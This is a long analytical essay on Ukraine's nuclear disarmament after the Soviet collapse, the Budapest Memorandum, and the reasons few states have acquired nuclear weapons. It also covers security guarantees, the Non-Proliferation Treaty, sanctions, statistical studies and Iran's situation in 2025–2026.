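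Kostenko, who was in parliament at the time, says the idea came up during the debate without preparation. He believes that Moscow wrote the whole plan for Ukraine's disarmament. He cites a Russian arms expert, Sergey Rogov, who told him at a conference in Italy that Soviet officials had worked out by the end of 1989 how Russia could get all the weapons if the union collapsed. Even if the story is accurate, it does not show that Moscow had anything to do with the clause, and Vasylenko's explanation is simpler.

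In December 1991 Ukraine promised to let Russia remove the tactical weapons by July 1992 and the strategic ones by the end of 1994. Relations then worsened quickly as the two countries argued over Crimea and the Soviet fleet based there. In a leaked letter, Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, recommended pressuring Kyiv by questioning Ukraine's right to Crimea.

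Kravchuk halted the tactical withdrawals in February 1992, saying that Ukraine could not check whether Russia was destroying the weapons. In April parliament backed him and demanded security guarantees for the first time. The transfers resumed the same month. Sinovets and Budjeryn say this followed an agreement with Yeltsin that let Ukrainians observe the destruction. In the forum, Sinovets gives a different account based on Budjeryn's book. In that account, Ukraine's defence ministry was heavily under Russian influence and resumed the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent. Kostenko visited a Russian dismantling site that November and says workers were destroying only the casings and saving the uranium and plutonium.

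In May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol. Under the protocol, the last three became parties to START, the treaty on reducing strategic weapons that Washington and Moscow had signed in 1991. In return, they committed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

Ukraine was therefore a recognised successor to the Soviet Union but had to give up its share of the arsenal. In December 1992 its foreign ministry argued that Ukraine had had as much right as Russia to become a nuclear state. By early 1993 Ukraine's claim to own the weapons was the most controversial part of its policy. To Kravchuk and his diplomats, ownership meant that Ukraine deserved compensation and security guarantees. Kostenko argued that Ukraine was already a nuclear state and should keep the 46 SS-24 missiles until they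 wore out.

Russia rejected the claim because the treaty recognised only nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear states, and had no category for a temporary nuclear power. American officials thought the ownership debate unproductive and tried to avoid it, but in practice they accepted much of Ukraine's case by agreeing that it was entitled to the value of the uranium and by negotiating directly with Kyiv over the missiles and bombers.

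In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START on the condition that Ukraine would at first give up only 36 per cent of its missiles and 42 per cent of its warheads. Giving up the rest would depend on money and guarantees. The United States and Russia refused to accept this as a ratification. Pifer wonders whether parliament was playing the "bad cop" so that Ukraine's diplomats could get better terms. When he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019, the official avoided answering.

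### The Trilateral Statement and the last warheads

After a meeting between Kravchuk and Yeltsin in September 1993 failed to settle the matter, the United States joined the talks. Pifer says that Ukraine needed to know what would protect it once the weapons were gone, how it would be compensated for the uranium, who would pay to dismantle the weapons, and where and on what terms they would be dismantled.

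The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on the terms of Ukraine's disarmament in the Trilateral Statement of 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would dilute their highly enriched uranium and return an equivalent amount as reactor fuel, less the cost of conversion. The United States contributed $60 million to help Russia start producing the fuel and $175 million to help Ukraine begin dismantling missiles and silos, according to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*. Ukraine would also receive security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Workers had already begun taking warheads off the missiles, according to *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (US Department of State, 1994).

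Budjeryn thinks recognition that the warheads had been Ukraine's to give up mattered as much as the payment. Kostenko says Ukraine sold them far too cheaply and values the arsenal at more than $100 billion. It is hard to see who would have paid that, since Russia was the only acceptable buyer for working warheads. The uranium's value as reactor fuel is therefore a better guide to what Ukraine could have charged.

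Parliament dropped its conditions on START after the statement. In November 1994 it voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on condition that the nuclear powers first gave Ukraine security guarantees in an international legal document, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. Ukraine joined the treaty on 5 December, when the leaders of Russia, the United States, Britain and Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996. Ukraine had eliminated the last of the missiles, silos and bombers by the end of 2001, except for some missiles and bombers it gave Russia in return for debt relief.

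### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan also had Soviet strategic weapons without the launch codes, but they gave the weapons up with much less argument. Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. Its parliament was united and agreed with Russia, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of Budjeryn's book.

Kazakhstan joined the treaty in early 1994. It arguably had a better legal claim to nuclear status than Ukraine, because the treaty recognises states that tested a weapon before 1967 and the Soviet Union had tested its bombs on Kazakh territory from 1949. Kazakhstan used the claim to seek financial help. Once President Nursultan Nazarbayev decided to sign, nobody in parliament opposed him.

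The lack of codes cannot explain why Ukraine held out longest, since none of the three countries had them. Robin Möser, who wrote a history of South Africa's disarmament, highlights Budjeryn's finding that each country's willingness to disarm depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Ukraine's relations were the worst, and a strong nationalist group in its parliament also pressed for a better deal.

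### How voluntary was it?

From the autumn of 1991, the United States insisted that the Soviet Union could have only one nuclear successor. Budjeryn describes the first Bush administration's approach as "disarm or else". The Clinton administration was more willing to offer incentives, which worked better. Economic aid still depended on disarmament, and by 1994 Ukraine was the third-largest recipient of American foreign aid.

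American pressure may at times have slowed Ukraine's disarmament. Kravchuk complained that "pressure always provokes counter-pressure", and Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk said that Ukraine would have ratified START much earlier under a different American policy. Ukrainian politicians had also noticed that Washington paid attention to them mainly because of the weapons. Ian Brzezinski, an American who advised the parliament, told visitors in 1994 that Ukrainians expected the United States to stop a Russian invasion as long as the weapons were there.

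Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine's leaders wanted the weapons for bargaining and hardly ever considered using them to deter Russia. In February 1993 the foreign ministry listed the advantages and disadvantages of being a nuclear state and put deterrence last among the advantages. It stressed that Ukraine would become a target for other nuclear powers. Kravchuk told a Dutch interviewer that even a conventional missile could cause a catastrophe if it hit a nuclear power station, and concluded that all nuclear weapons should be destroyed. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander, was the only politician who argued openly for a deterrent. He wanted to run it jointly with Russia and seemed more concerned about the United States than about Russia. The foreign ministry opposed his plan because it would have bound Ukraine to Moscow again.

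This account may overstate how little interest there was. Many of the documents are still classified, and Kravchuk and Kostenko gave their interviews more than twenty years later. In the 2025 forum, Sinovets cites another interview with Kravchuk as evidence that he was apparently interested in a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. She adds that he wanted American money to build a warhead dismantling plant in Ukraine, which could also have been used to rebuild weapons. Still, there is no good evidence that Ukraine went beyond feasibility studies.

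Ukraine's goal of disarming was more voluntary than the timing or terms. Parliament chose to renounce nuclear weapons in 1990 without American pressure, and Ukraine never formally abandoned that goal. Möser writes that Ukrainian leaders argued only about how and when to disarm. At her book launch, Budjeryn said that Ukraine had a "real if high-risk option" of keeping the weapons, according to a summary by a Vienna research centre (VCDNP, *Inheriting the Bomb*, 2023). But Ukraine would probably have kept some of its missiles for several more years if the United States and Russia had let it.

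### What did the Budapest Memorandum promise?

In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced nuclear aggression. Budjeryn points out that nearly all of this came from the UN Charter, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security, and existing promises to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The only new provision was for the signatories to consult if questions arose about the commitments.

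Ukraine had wanted much more, preferably a treaty that the US Senate would ratify. James Timbie, who advised the State Department during the talks, said the United States was unwilling to take on new security commitments, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a report on a 2019 conference. The Americans therefore offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees". They did not promise to defend Ukraine, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking it.

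It is also unsettled whether the promises were legally binding. Budjeryn told Giacomo in 2022 that they were not, but a later interview with her is titled *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding* (Pankieiev). The answer would affect how lawyers describe Russia's conduct. But even if binding, the promises would not have obliged the United States or Britain to send troops, because neither had promised to.

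Russia broke its promises in 2014, when it seized and annexed Crimea and then stirred up a war in eastern Ukraine. On 5 March the other signatories met in Paris to hold the consultations that the memorandum provided for. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The memorandum also relied partly on the Security Council, where Russia, the state most likely to attack Ukraine, had a veto. When the United States and Britain took the matter there, Russia vetoed the resolution.

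Western governments gave Ukraine military aid afterwards, but Budjeryn criticises them for not presenting it as a way of honouring the memorandum. She thinks this would have shown other states that disarming does not mean facing an attacker alone. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 made the breach far worse. In her view, it damaged the basic bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a state should not become less secure by giving up nuclear weapons. She also asks what anyone could now promise North Korea. Pifer expects future disarmament deals to require firmer commitments. Promises like those of 1994 may now persuade hardly anyone, so states that want others to give up nuclear weapons would have to offer more.

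### Was giving up the weapons a mistake?

In 1993, before Ukraine had decided whether to give up the weapons, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that it would keep a nuclear deterrent and argued that it should. He thought Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional weapons and that no other state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Steven Miller of Harvard argued against a Ukrainian deterrent in the same issue. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that after an organisation gave members of parliament Ukrainian translations of both articles, the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

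Mearsheimer was wrong about what Ukraine would do, and his claim about conventional weapons now looks too strong, since Ukraine stopped Russia from taking Kyiv in 2022. But he was right that nobody would guarantee Ukraine's security, and he foresaw the danger from Russia when most officials did not. Pifer admits this, and says disarmament might have gone very differently if Kyiv had seriously believed Russia would invade one day. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons.

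Bivings finds it hard to imagine that Russia would have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine. This is plausible if Ukraine had already had a working deterrent in 2014 or 2022. But to get one, Ukraine would first have had to seize control of the weapons in the 1990s, when they could not yet deter Russia and the attempt would have given Russia a reason to attack. Participants in the Belfer Center conference thought Russia would at least have tried to sabotage the effort and might have used force, and that Ukraine might not be independent today if it had tried to take control. Several of them had negotiated the disarmament and had reason to defend it, but their argument about the danger of this period is strong.

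Ukraine would also have lost much of its Western support if it had kept the weapons. Pifer lists American and European aid, loans from the International Monetary Fund, and closer ties with NATO. The National Security Archive argues that Ukrainians who now regret the decision ignore these potential losses. *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (National Security Archive, 2024) describes the deal as a trade of deteriorating warheads for reactor fuel, relief from oil and gas debts, and international standing.

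Kostenko thinks Ukraine should have reduced the arsenal in stages and held out for real guarantees, such as NATO membership. He does not argue that it should have stayed a nuclear power forever. He claims that Les Aspin, the US defence secretary, told the Ukrainians in June 1993 that Washington was ready to work with them instead of Russia. But that November Washington rejected parliament's plan to disarm in stages, and Timbie's account suggests that no binding guarantee was on offer. Ukraine might have got more money by waiting, but a promise of defence was less likely.

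Budjeryn thinks disarming was the right decision and blames the West for neglecting the memorandum afterwards. Her reviewers in the 2025 forum mostly accept her account of the 1990s but are gloomier about what followed. Möser calls the memorandum "a profoundly useless document". Sinovets thinks the case is bad news for non-proliferation because Russia's nuclear weapons have helped keep Western troops out of the war. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, is more positive about the memorandum. She argued at the Belfer Center conference that it gave Ukraine two decades of peaceful development, but that Ukraine did not use the time well enough to reform its defence.

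Budjeryn is probably right, judging by the evidence from the 1990s. Ukraine could have taken control of some of the weapons, but it would have risked its independence and economy for an arsenal it could not yet maintain. The assurances failed, but that does not mean that keeping the weapons would have worked.

### The search for firmer guarantees

The war raised Ukrainian support for becoming a nuclear state again to 49.3 per cent in the second half of 2014, above the previous high of 33 per cent in 1994. In March 2014 a group of centrist members of parliament proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in July a right-wing party introduced a bill to restore Ukraine's nuclear status. Neither proposal changed government policy.

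President Volodymyr Zelensky has criticised the Budapest Memorandum, but he has looked mainly to allies for security. In 2023 he began seeking agreements with other governments to help Ukraine against future attacks. By mid-May 2024 Ukraine had concluded or was negotiating such agreements with 32 countries, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine.

In November 2024 *The Times* reported that Ukraine could develop a crude nuclear bomb within months, citing a briefing paper prepared for the country's defence ministry. *More exasperation than anything* (Meduza, 2024) reports that the foreign ministry denied any such plan and said Ukraine remained committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The estimate seems optimistic. Ukraine has plenty of nuclear expertise, but Budjeryn wrote in the 2025 forum that it still could not enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. SIPRI's survey of nuclear forces in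 January 2026 did not list Ukraine among the nuclear-armed states.

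## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He had in mind a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, McNamara expected eight more nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow as the bomb became two to five times cheaper.

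McNamara's list was more accurate than Kennedy's number. Four of the eight countries on it built bombs, although only China and Israel had them by 1973. The other four never did, and the many others expected to follow never followed.

Most early forecasters assumed that any state able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in March 1960, a month after the first French test, that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the "physical ability". Moeed Yusuf, who reviewed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, found that the overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. Forecasts were still pessimistic a year after India's 1974 test, when the CIA listed ten states that might be next. Since that test, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons.

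The ability to build nuclear weapons spread, but most states that had it did not build any. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists 28 states that had nuclear power reactors, finished or under construction, but did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. They include Canada, Japan, Italy, Sweden and both German states. A power reactor alone is not enough to make a bomb, but several of these countries had far more nuclear expertise than Pakistan or North Korea, so secrecy is a poor explanation for their restraint.

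The other explanations fall into two broad types. Supply-side controls, such as export limits, make the technology harder to get. Demand-side measures, such as alliances and sanctions, make a government want it less.

### Protection from an ally

A government that can rely on another state's nuclear weapons has less need for its own. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both offered their allies this protection. Robichaud describes it as a trade, because both countries expected most of their allies to do without the bomb.

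The United States could also press allies to give up nuclear weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its protection. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops, and it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, and South Korea cancelled it in early 1976. South Korea had wanted a bomb because it doubted American protection, but it stopped mainly because it was not willing to lose the protection it still had.

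Taiwan stopped because of American pressure, without a formal security guarantee. It had started its programme after China's first test in 1964, and continued some of the work after the United States objected in the 1970s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan eight years earlier, but Taiwan still relied on the Americans for arms and reactor fuel.

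An American security guarantee did not stop Britain and France, which both belonged to NATO when they tested their first bombs. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk an American city to defend a French one. A guarantee may be enough for an ally that believes it, or for one that cannot risk offending its protector, but neither description fit France in 1960.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the exporters

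Some governments might want the bomb only because they fear that a neighbour is building one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses this fear by having both countries promise not to build one and letting inspectors check. It gave little reassurance in its early years because France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were also outside it.

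Only a few of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, are known to have pursued nuclear weapons after joining. That low number may overstate the treaty's effect, because a government that does not want the bomb gives up little by joining, and its membership may reflect a decision it had already made. Joining also doesn't prove that a government has stopped pursuing the bomb. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while its weapons programme was running.

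Inspectors are most useful where a state cannot hide the production of fissile material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies succeeded in the past because this material is hard to get and the plants that make it are visible. A state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory, where outsiders would struggle to notice the work.

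Even large plants can go unnoticed for years. American intelligence spotted North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised in 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium. According to Miller, American officials were not convinced until 1989 that North Korea wanted weapons. By the time the United States had organised an international response in 1992, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Allison and Herzog point out that monitoring has tended to improve suddenly after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme.

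Export controls have a clearer record of interrupting programmes. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying it was for nuclear energy. Miller finds that the United States at least partly succeeded in each case, either by preventing the sale or by getting stricter safeguards. Pakistan still built a bomb, using centrifuge designs that Khan had stolen. If Kemp is right that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge by itself, export controls mainly hold back states that cannot run their own research programme or are unwilling to wait for its results.

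### Sanctions and the states that never started

Sanctions have a poor reputation because they rarely stop a programme that is already running. The United States sanctioned Pakistan in 1979, then relented when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The United Nations imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first test, and North Korea kept building weapons.

In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the long list of failed sanctions is misleading, because the threat of sanctions can still work well. On this view, a leader who expects sanctions to hurt will not start a nuclear weapons programme, so the United States never has to impose them. The leaders who start anyway are those with the least to lose, and sanctions then fail against them.

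Miller's argument resembles the best defence of secrecy, which is that the governments it stopped left no programme for historians to study. However, Miller can test his version. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, and sanctions would do more harm to states that depended on the United States for trade or security. If he is right, dependent states should not have started programmes after those laws passed, while isolated states should have continued to do so. This is roughly what happened. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States, had begun their programmes earlier. The later starters included Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria, none of which had much American support to lose.

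In the same years, though, exporters tightened their rules after India's test, and more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same isolated governments also had the worst relations with Washington, and so the most reason to fear an American attack. Miller's evidence supports the view that sanctions had an effect, but it doesn't fully separate that effect from these other possible causes.

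Libya is the main case of a state that gave up an active nuclear programme largely to escape sanctions. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 in response to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and the United States had its own. Muammar Gaddafi wanted foreign investment in Libya's oil industry. He settled the Lockerbie case in 2003 and renounced his nuclear programme that December. The American invasion of Iraq earlier that year and the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo may have hurried his decision. Much of his equipment was still in crates, so he was giving up very little.

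Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons.

### Bombing the programme

An air strike can quickly destroy a nuclear facility that took years to build. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best example of a successful strike, because Syria is not known to have tried again. But the civil war that began there less than four years later would have made a second attempt very difficult.

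Iraq had more time to respond after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and it responded by moving its work to places where inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies were not looking. According to Miller, it acquired enrichment technology largely without other governments noticing. A CIA report of 1983 found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor soon to have a bomb in the 1990s. The analysts were watching for the kind of programme that Israel had bombed. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme. Hymans, who stresses how little enriched uranium Iraq had made, would put it much further away.

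### States that did not want the bomb

Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. He ties it to the taboo against using them, which grew as people learned what had happened in Hiroshima. Groups of states have also made the norm into law through treaties that declare their regions free of nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first, which dates from 1967. The South Pacific, South-East Asia, Central Asia and parts of Africa followed.

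It is hard to tell a government that obeys a norm against nuclear weapons from one that has no use for them, since neither builds any. Better evidence comes from states that had both the means to build them and a reason to want them.

Sweden considered building nuclear weapons but decided against it. It was neutral, had no formal security guarantee, lay close to the Soviet Union and had its own reactors and aircraft industry. Swedish military researchers began studying the bomb soon after the Second World War, and in the 1950s senior officers asked for one. The governing Social Democrats split over the issue, with their women's organisation leading the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept postponing the decision, and by 1968, when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had dropped the idea. The main cause was domestic opposition, but the armed forces had also lost enthusiasm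 once they saw that they would have to pay for the bomb from the conventional weapons budget.

Argentina and Brazil remained without nuclear weapons mainly because their rivalry ended. Under military rule, both countries secretly developed enrichment plants, partly because each was watching the other. Civilian presidents took over in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985 and began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect them. Both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later in the 1990s, so the treaty cannot have stopped them. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever intended to build a weapon, so it may have given up only the option of building one, not an active bomb programme.

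Lack of motive probably explains more non-nuclear states than anything else, because most governments never took even Sweden's early steps. But it is also the easiest explanation to apply after the fact, since one can say of any state without the bomb that it must not have wanted it enough. Motive also depends on the other measures. South Korea's interest in the bomb, for example, grew when American protection seemed to shrink.

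### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have tried to separate these causes with statistics. They usually treat each country in each year as one observation and ask which characteristics make a weapons programme more likely to begin. Many studies divide nuclear proliferation into three stages. A state "explores" nuclear weapons when it seriously considers building them, and "pursues" them when it takes an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing dedicated technology. It "acquires" them when it has its first weapon.

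Sonali Singh and Christopher Way applied this approach to data from 1945 to 2000 in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They estimated the chance that a state would move to each stage. Industrial capacity, a lasting rivalry and frequent military disputes all made proliferation more likely, and an alliance with a great power made it less likely.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied which states had nuclear weapons programmes between 1939 and 1992, and which had the weapons. Security threats helped to explain both. Technical capacity also helped to explain which states had programmes, while economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which got weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation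 worldwide. One would expect this if the states that joined were mainly those with no interest in nuclear weapons.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber combined a statistical analysis of data from 1945 to 2000 with a case study of South Korea. They concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce the chance that an ally will seek nuclear weapons. The statistics may understate the effect, because protectors often give guarantees to states in dangerous places, which would otherwise be among the most likely to want such weapons.

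Two studies from 2009 found that foreign help makes proliferation more likely. For *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* counted only transfers of bomb designs and of enrichment or reprocessing technology, and found that the states receiving them were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

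Miller's 2017 study measured something different from Fuhrmann's, which it seems to contradict. Miller counted only power reactors that were running or under construction. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. A government may sign such an agreement partly because it is already interested in the bomb, in which case the agreement did not cause that interest.

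Miller used data from 1954 to 2000. In a simple comparison, states with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20 per cent for other states. He also ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for wealth and industry or for political conditions. In seven of them, states with energy programmes were slightly less likely to pursue the bomb, and the effect was not statistically significant in any of the models. In one model that accounted for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 per cent higher for states with energy programmes, but industrial capacity raised the odds sevenfold.

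Miller's explanation is political. A state that builds power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign spies. It also becomes easier to punish, because most such states import their fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

### Too few cases

Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that researchers in this field have very few cases and disagree about how to classify them. Miller's simple comparison, for example, covers almost 6,200 country-years, but its percentages imply only about 15 programme starts, four of them in states with a reactor running or under construction. Without two of those four, the difference between these states and the rest would almost disappear.

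Iran is one of the doubtful cases. Construction of its first power reactor began in 1975 but had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme, during its war with Iraq. When Miller left Iran out, the only result that had come close to showing an effect of energy programmes was no longer near statistical significance.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a weapons programme. Way classes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having pursued the bomb, but Bleek thinks they only explored it. These are four of the 17 programmes in Miller's comparison of which states succeeded. The results also depend on whether North Korea counts as having had an energy programme. A foreign consortium began building power reactors there in 2002 but stopped the following year. The table shows the share of weapons programmes that produced a bomb for each way of classifying these states.

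| Whose list of weapons programmes | Did North Korea have an energy programme? | Success rate with an energy programme | Success rate without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Way | No | 44% | 37.5% |
| Way | Yes | 50% | 28.5% |
| Bleek | No | 50% | 60% |
| Bleek | Yes | 55% | 50% |

Reclassifying one country turns a small advantage for energy programmes into a large one on Way's list, and a disadvantage into an advantage on Bleek's. Miller reports that researchers have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of proliferation. There are so few weapons programmes to explain that some of these predictors probably fit by chance. The findings on threats, industry and alliances deserve more trust than the rest because they also match what happened in individual cases.

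### Does any study measure secrecy?

None of these six studies measures secrecy. Kroenig comes closest, because his category of sensitive assistance includes bomb designs, which secrecy is supposed to protect. But he counts them together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Pakistan received both a bomb design and fissile material from China, so its success cannot show how much the design helped. Jo and Gartzke's measure of technical capacity includes whether a country has metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and explosives specialists. This measures a country's skills, which are different from the information that other governments withheld from it.

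Better evidence on the effect of secrecy would be hard to get. A researcher would need to compare states that had access to the secrets with otherwise similar states that did not, but American secrecy applied to nearly every country at once. It loosened over the decades, but industry, alliances and export controls were changing too, so a comparison between decades would mix all their effects. Britain was an exception, because the United States shared information with it during the war and stopped in 1946, but one country is not enough for a statistical comparison.

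Statistical studies can explain much of the pattern of proliferation without reference to secrecy. This leaves less for secrecy to explain, but it is not direct evidence that secrecy failed.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran has faced nearly every kind of pressure that the rival explanations describe. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has been under sanctions for years and has had its nuclear sites bombed twice. Its government denies wanting a weapon.

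On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month, complaining that it had not condemned the attacks. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again.

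The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants. The condition of another plant, at Isfahan, is unknown, and the enriched uranium is unaccounted for. If Iran further enriched its 440 kilograms of 60 per cent material, it would have enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran has kept inspectors out of nearly all its declared facilities except the Bushehr power station (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*).

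This resembles Iraq after 1981, except that Iran already has highly enriched uranium. The bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich more. It also led to the loss of the inspections that had shown other governments where the uranium was, so nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how far it is from a bomb.

Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. After a ceasefire began in April 2026, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum in June. Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. By 1 December, the talks had been deadlocked for months and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (The Times of Israel's *Qatar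 touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran's security chief has also ruled out sending the uranium abroad under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". He is probably right about the Security Council, but the vote puts on record that most of the board regards Iran as in breach.

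### The treaty after a third failed review

Iran was also the main obstacle at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation insisted that the final document include a statement that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran would not accept being singled out, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text for adoption.

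By then negotiators had cut much of the draft's content. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they had removed the reference to Iran's non-compliance, the concerns about North Korea's weapons, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

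Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is less alarmed, noting that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. He thinks reviews should not focus on such disputes. The treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, and the failure did not end inspections or duties for any of the 191 parties. However, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds that the parties remain divided over every part of the bargain (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses).

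The complaint from states without nuclear weapons has some merit. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, bombed safeguarded nuclear facilities in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has never joined the treaty. Other governments could conclude that joining the treaty does not protect them, or that breaking its rules is dangerous. The Iranian members of parliament who want to leave the treaty have drawn the first conclusion.

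### Talk of the bomb among American allies

If guarantees restrain allies, allies should become more interested in the bomb when they doubt those guarantees. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April, the United States responded by giving South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In repeated polls, about 70 per cent of South Koreans have favoured their country having its own bomb.

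Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons. He was also interested in France's offer to discuss protecting other European countries with its arsenal. Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum had already made written promises look weak, and many Europeans had begun to doubt American promises too.

Politicians may say such things to get more protection, as Ukraine's leaders did in the early 1990s, rather than to prepare a weapons programme. South Korea would also have much more to lose than Iran or North Korea did, because it depends on foreign trade and imported reactor fuel. By Miller's reasoning, this should deter it from starting a programme if it still expects the United States to punish an ally for building the bomb.

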